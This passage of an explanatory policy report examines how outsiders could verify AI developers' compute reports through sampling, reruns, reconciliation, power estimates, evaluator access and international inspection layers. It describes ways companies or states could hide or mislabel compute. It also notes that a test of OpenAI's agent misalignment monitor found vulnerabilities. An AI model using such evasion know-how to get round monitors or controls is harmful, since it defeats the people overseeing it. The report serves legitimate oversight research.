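Dean and Larsen would start by adding the report to the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, but companies would have to volunteer the compute figures. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small for companies the size of Anthropic, which spent that much on compute about every half hour in the first half of 2026.

The framework may also reveal little about how a company actually works. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate safety policy of its own. He worries that any company could formally meet a legal reporting duty without meaning much by it. In a compute report, at least, the figures have to add up to the company's total compute.

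Dean and Larsen would like to move the reports into financial disclosures, where false statements carry more serious consequences. Anthropic's filing shows that such disclosures could also reveal growth that percentage shares alone would mostly miss. Its estimated spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year, from $1.20 billion to $5.93 billion, while those uses rose from about half to two thirds of its compute spending.

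But the filing doesn't separate capabilities work from safety research, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers, or how its compute divides among types of chip. Financial reports usually come out every three months and cover only companies that sell shares to the public. OpenAI has filed confidentially but doesn't plan to go public this year, according to Tom's Hardware. Google and Meta already publish accounts, but these cover the whole company, so their AI labs' compute is mixed in with that of advertising and other products.

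A new law could require exactly the figures that a regulator needs, but it would be hard to pass. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but Trump opposes pacing and binding AI rules. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, but he expects overriding a veto to be hard. An override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted for it, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Congress could instead attach a reporting duty to a bill that the president can't easily veto, as it is doing with the Chip Security Act.

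### Responses so far

By early December 2026, no leading AI company or government seems to have publicly accepted or rejected VCAD. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals got a cool reception outside Anthropic. Amodei's list of principles doesn't mention a division of compute, though it might fit under risk assessments or pacing if Congress turned the list into a bill.

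Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are due to join them, according to InfoCom. These numbers don't show how much compute moves with the staff, because a team of 100 could use only a few chips or a large cluster.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let in outside evaluators, who could in principle examine the logs. OpenAI's version is only partial, according to thezvi in *AI #197*. He thinks neither company has given evaluators everything an employee can see, because each has trade secrets to protect.

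## Can an outsider check a compute report?

An outsider checking a company's compute log needs to check whether the listed chips did the work recorded for them and whether the log includes all the compute the company used. Most of the evidence about the chips' work is inside the company, in its code and job records and with its staff, while much of the evidence about whether the log is complete is held by other companies, such as chipmakers, cloud providers and electricity suppliers.

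### Checking the work in the log

A large developer runs too many jobs for anyone to check them all, so an auditor would examine a sample. Suppose 6% of a company's compute is in the wrong category. The auditor picks GPU-hours at random and looks up the job that used each one, which makes large jobs more likely to come up. With 50 picks, the chance of finding at least one mislabelled job is 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%. Estimating the share of compute that is mislabelled takes a larger sample. If 60 of 1,000 picks were mislabelled, the true share would probably be between 4.5% and 7.5%.

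These figures assume that reviewers recognise every mislabelled job they check. If they missed half, the chance of finding at least one with 50 picks would fall to 78%, and the 1,000 picks would suggest an error of 3%. Besides the label, reviewers therefore need the code, which shows what the job did, the list of datasets it worked on, and the links between jobs, which show what started it and where its results went. If these leave doubt, the reviewer has to ask the people who ran the job.

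AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests starting with the jobs that use the most compute and checking whether they are capabilities research. This could cover a lot of compute quickly. On the Japanese cluster SAKURAONE, the few jobs on 17 or more machines used 73.3% of the chip-time. If a developer's cluster looked similar, people could review all the large jobs and leave the rest to an automatic classifier. Even if the classifier miscategorized a tenth of the remaining compute, the error would be only 2.7% of the total. People would still have to check a random sample of the classifier's decisions to estimate its error rate.

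A classifier that does well on ordinary jobs may do worse once somebody has a reason to mislead it. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misalignment. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities in the system. A compute classifier would need the same kind of testing before anyone relied on it, although it would look for mislabelled jobs rather than misbehaving agents.

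For training runs, the auditor can also compare the compute estimated from the model with the compute estimated from the chip-hours. A gap like the 16% for Llama 3.1 405B would not be a concern. But if the reported hours implied a utilisation of 10% when similar runs reach 40%, the auditor would ask what else the chips had been used for.

### Repeating part of the work

An auditor can also rerun part of a job. Developers save checkpoints during a training run, so the auditor could load one, run the recorded code on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. A match would be strong evidence that the log describes that stretch of training correctly. Repeating 1% of a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take 1,000 H100s about 11 days at 40% utilisation. The auditor would need a small cluster, which the company would want to be very secure.

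An outside auditor who repeats a training run may not get exactly the same results, even if the original record is accurate, because computers round their results and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. Different chips may add numbers in different orders, and the rounding differences can grow over a long training run. The auditor then can't easily tell a rounding difference from a false record. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) addresses this problem.

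Researchers have since made more progress with inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the rounding follows predictable rules, so a verifier can reproduce a result exactly by simulating the original chip in software. In the comments on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a critic conceded that exact repetition burdened inference less than he had thought, but still objected that extending it to all training would take enormous re-engineering. That matters for compute reports because training and experiments are the uses a cap would limit.

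The company's computers could also produce a mathematical proof that they did a calculation correctly, which the auditor could check without seeing the data. Producing these proofs is still very slow. The 2024 paper cites a system that took more than eight minutes to produce proofs for 20 images, and that was for inference, which is much simpler to prove than training. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* lists thirteen open problems that researchers would have to solve before such proofs could work for the largest models.

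An auditor cannot use either method to determine what a job was for. Repeating an experiment exactly can confirm that it used 10,000 GPU-hours, but somebody still has to judge whether it was capabilities research.

### Looking for compute that is missing from the log

To find missing compute, an auditor can compare the log with records that exist for other reasons. Accountants call this reconciliation. An invented example for a company that reports one million H100-equivalents might look like this:

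| Item | Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | Invoices and delivery records | 450,000 |
| Chips rented | Cloud contracts and bills | + 620,000 |
| Chips scrapped or returned | Disposal records | − 40,000 |
| Chips rented out to others | Contracts with customers | − 20,000 |
| What the log should contain | | 1,010,000 |
| What the log contains | Company's log | 1,000,000 |
| Unexplained | | 10,000 (1%) |

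An auditor can use this comparison to find unlogged chips that the company paid for, but would miss a contract that is absent from both the log and the files the company hands over. The auditor would therefore also ask the main chipmakers and cloud providers what they had supplied to the company, much as a financial auditor asks a bank to confirm a client's balance.

Asking every supplier is harder when there are many small ones. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes San Francisco Compute, a company that searches the world for spare capacity and rents it to customers ranging from start-ups to Nvidia. One site it looked at was in what seemed to be a converted chicken coop. A developer would need many such sites to add much to a million chips, but a few could matter for a rule about research agents, which need much less hardware. Developers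 might also divide a large job among several providers. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that this could probably be detected using information that cloud providers can realistically collect.

An auditor could also look for missing compute in a company's payments. Renting 60,000 H100s for 90 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $260 million, or 6% of what Anthropic spent on compute in an average 90 days in the first half of 2026. An auditor with access to the accounts should be able to trace a sum that large. But a payment gives only a rough estimate of the compute it bought. According to SemiAnalysis figures in the Hindustan Times article, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, so the same payment could buy different amounts of compute depending on when the company signed.

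Published accounts are less useful than the contracts behind them. National Law Review's *AI Data Center Construction* (2026) explains that some companies build data centres through joint ventures, separate companies set up for one project, or deals in which they sell a building and lease it back. These arrangements can obscure how much a company has committed to a project, and companies present their spending in different ways.

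Announcements are even weaker evidence. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 550,000 Nvidia chips as deployed at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, based on a post by Elon Musk in late September 2026. A June prospectus listed 220,000 chips as brought online. Both numbers may have been correct when published, but delivery records and meter readings would be better evidence.

### How precise is an electricity bill?

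Electricity can reveal chips that are running at a known site but missing from the log. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's peak demand by multiplying four numbers: the rated power of each chip, the number of chips, an allowance for other hardware, and an allowance for cooling and the rest of the building. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. With Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.82 for other hardware and an assumed 1.2 for the building, 100,000 of them would need:

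700 W × 100,000 × 1.82 × 1.2 ≈ 153 megawatts

If the site drew 250 megawatts, the auditor would know that something else was running there. A smaller gap would be hard to interpret. Epoch AI's other figure of 1,450 watts for an H100 and its supporting equipment would give 174 megawatts, which is 14% more for the same chips. Power use also varies with the job. Electricity readings are therefore good for finding a large unlisted cluster, but they can't confirm a log to within a few per cent unless somebody first measures how much power the site's machines draw on known jobs.

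Estimates from public information are even less precise. Epoch AI's high estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 is about twice its low estimate. Outside researchers could notice if a report left out half of a company's chips, but not if it left out 6%.

### What a 6% error would allow

Dean and Larsen propose that a third-party auditor verify each compute report, and that the report list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. They don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have strong reasons to get around it. They list seven kinds of attack on the figures. They worry most about attacks such as using compute that isn't in the company's own records and putting capabilities work in the wrong category, because either can happen without anyone explicitly lying. They also mention conspiracies that the company's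 leaders don't know about.

They argue that additional measures could let an auditor limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure of this kind. That figure doesn't apply to the ordinary initial report, which would lack those measures. It is also an estimate rather than a measurement, because no company has built such a system.

For a company with one million H100-equivalents, 6% of all its compute is 60,000 chips. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they could perform:

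60,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × (7.78 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

That is almost five times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and enough to train a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. If the 6% referred only to the compute allowed for capabilities work under a 20% cap, it would be 12,000 chips, still enough to train a model about the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

Whether it is acceptable for 6% of a company's total compute to go undetected depends on the rule. Under the 20% cap, it would let capabilities work rise from 20% to 26% of the total. If the company's compute grew 3.3-fold a year, capabilities work would return to its old level of 66 units after a little over nine months instead of twelve, so the cap would lose about a quarter of its effect. That seems tolerable. But if the rule banned all training runs above 10^26 operations, the same 6% could hide an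 entire prohibited run. It could also hide roughly 600,000 research agents running on a model with 100 billion active parameters.

The distribution of the error also matters. A single cluster of 60,000 H100s would draw about 92 megawatts, so it should be fairly easy to find. The same compute spread over thousands of mislabelled experiments would be much harder to find, but it couldn't produce a large model in one run. Unlike deliberate errors, honest mistakes go in both directions and partly cancel. A regulator would learn much more from an audit that reported the largest job that could have gone undetected as well as an overall error rate.

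Penalties can also reduce the error by giving the company a reason to look for its own mistakes. Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive and board liable for the figures would want to be very sure of them. Bracewell's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures In Focus* (2026) reports that the enforcement director of the SEC, the US financial regulator, promised in October to act when companies' disclosures about AI fall short. He was talking about what investors need to know, so his promise would help only if the compute figures were in a financial filing.

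### What evaluators can see at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Neither arrangement is known to include an audit of how each company divides its compute, but both show what access such an auditor might get.

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic cited compute information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, and offered deep access for evaluators as the alternative. This suggests that METR could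 see compute records if it asked, though Anthropic doesn't seem to have promised them.

Two of the exclusions would hinder a compute audit. Without customer data, an auditor would struggle to confirm that compute labelled "serving customers" was used for that. The number of active parameters might also be excluded as part of the architecture, and then the auditor couldn't calculate a model's training compute from its size.

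Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. A compute figure might well fall into one of those categories. METR's report on the acceleration of Anthropic's research shows how much redactions can remove, though it came from a separate arrangement, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the report's analysis of what might hold progress back, so readers can't tell how much a shortage of chips would.

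OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Depending on the evaluation, the four firms can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's list doesn't mention compute records or cluster logs. METR's part focuses on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so METR should at least learn a good deal about that one run.

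thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That condition would be a serious problem for a compute audit, because a conversation is often the only way to find out why somebody ran a job. OpenAI could prevent the auditor from publishing the explanation by declining to confirm it, though under Apollo's terms the auditor could at least say that OpenAI had declined.

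The companies that signed the White House accord in September have also promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The auditor is to check the safety and security of the companies' models. The quoted statement doesn't mention compute.

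### Who would do the auditing?

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors will have to register with the state, avoid financial ties that could affect their judgement, and keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Keeping documents that long would help with checking compute reports, because a company may delete its job records after a year. The registration rule was due to start in 2029, but Governor Newsom has ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The laws do not require any developer to hire an auditor.

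The word "audited" can also cover very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels of assurance that make clear what each kind of audit can and can't conclude. For a compute report, the lowest level might mean that the auditor had checked the total against the company's own log. A higher level might mean that the auditor had sampled the jobs and confirmed the number of chips with suppliers.

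There may not be enough qualified people for the higher levels. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop on AI verification, says that outside evaluators often have few resources and see little of how companies develop their models. It describes OpenMined's work on methods that would let an auditor run checks without the developer handing over its model. Such methods could also make companies more willing to open their compute logs.

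Something closer to a compute audit already exists for exported technology. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) recommends making third-party oversight a standard part of deals to deploy American AI abroad. The consultancy helped design and set up the controls behind a compute framework at G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and acknowledges its interest in the recommendation. The controls are mainly meant to stop hostile countries from exploiting American technology, so even a successful example wouldn't show that an auditor can separate capabilities research from other work.

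### Checks between rival states

A government can order a domestic company to open its records and punish it for lying. It has no such power over another government, which might help its own companies hide their work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could check each other without that power. The working paper, written mostly by researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, draws on 18 interviews with experts. It divides the problem much as a company audit would, into checking the declared uses of compute and making sure there are no undeclared ones, at either known or hidden data centres.

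They describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle be enough to verify compliance, so a state that defeated one could still be caught by the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Neither side may trust the chips' makers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
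| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Secure computers repeat some of the declared work and check that it all adds up to the site's measured use | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | It depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
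| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The last three need little new technology, and states could start using them fairly soon. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. For example, nobody can reliably work out how efficiently a given cluster should run a given job or how much power it should draw, so a state could declare a job as less efficient than it was, and inspectors couldn't be sure that the remaining capacity was idle.

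*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, sounds more optimistic. It lists the amount of compute and its division between training and inference among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. This is compatible with Baker and colleagues' findings if the brief is about cooperative developers, as its first method suggests, since that is an audit by people who have some access and trust. Baker and colleagues ask what would work against a state that is trying to cheat.

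*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains how network taps could work without exposing secrets. The country being checked keeps the recorded data and gives the other side only a signed hash, a short code calculated from the data. If anyone changed the data later, the code would no longer match. The other side can demand a check of a random part of the record. The country puts that part into a secure computer, which tests it and releases only the kind of result both sides agreed on beforehand. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from Oxford, also tries to use the data going in and out of a cluster to establish what the cluster did.

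A domestic auditor could borrow the idea by having a company hand over a hash of its log every two weeks. The company then couldn't rewrite old entries without being detected after learning which ones the auditor had chosen.

None of this helps with a data centre that the other side doesn't know about. In the comments on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a related proposal, its author calls this a very important problem that has to come first, and thinks the solutions are more political than technical. The Institute for Progress wants US intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other country's cooperation. It also wants the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency, to fund research on verification.

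The level of certainty required is a political decision. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that compares several possible agreements, notes that states may be able to agree only if they can verify compliance. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* gives an example from 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection was also a chance to spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

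Compute has the same problem, because a more detailed log gives the other side more confidence but also reveals more secrets. The problem may be worse for compute, since the same chips can do permitted work one day and forbidden work the next, and counting them doesn't show an inspector which kind they are doing.

Preparation would also take time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that some of the simpler technical measures would take around a year to put in place. If governments waited for an agreement before starting, they would spend that year relying mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.
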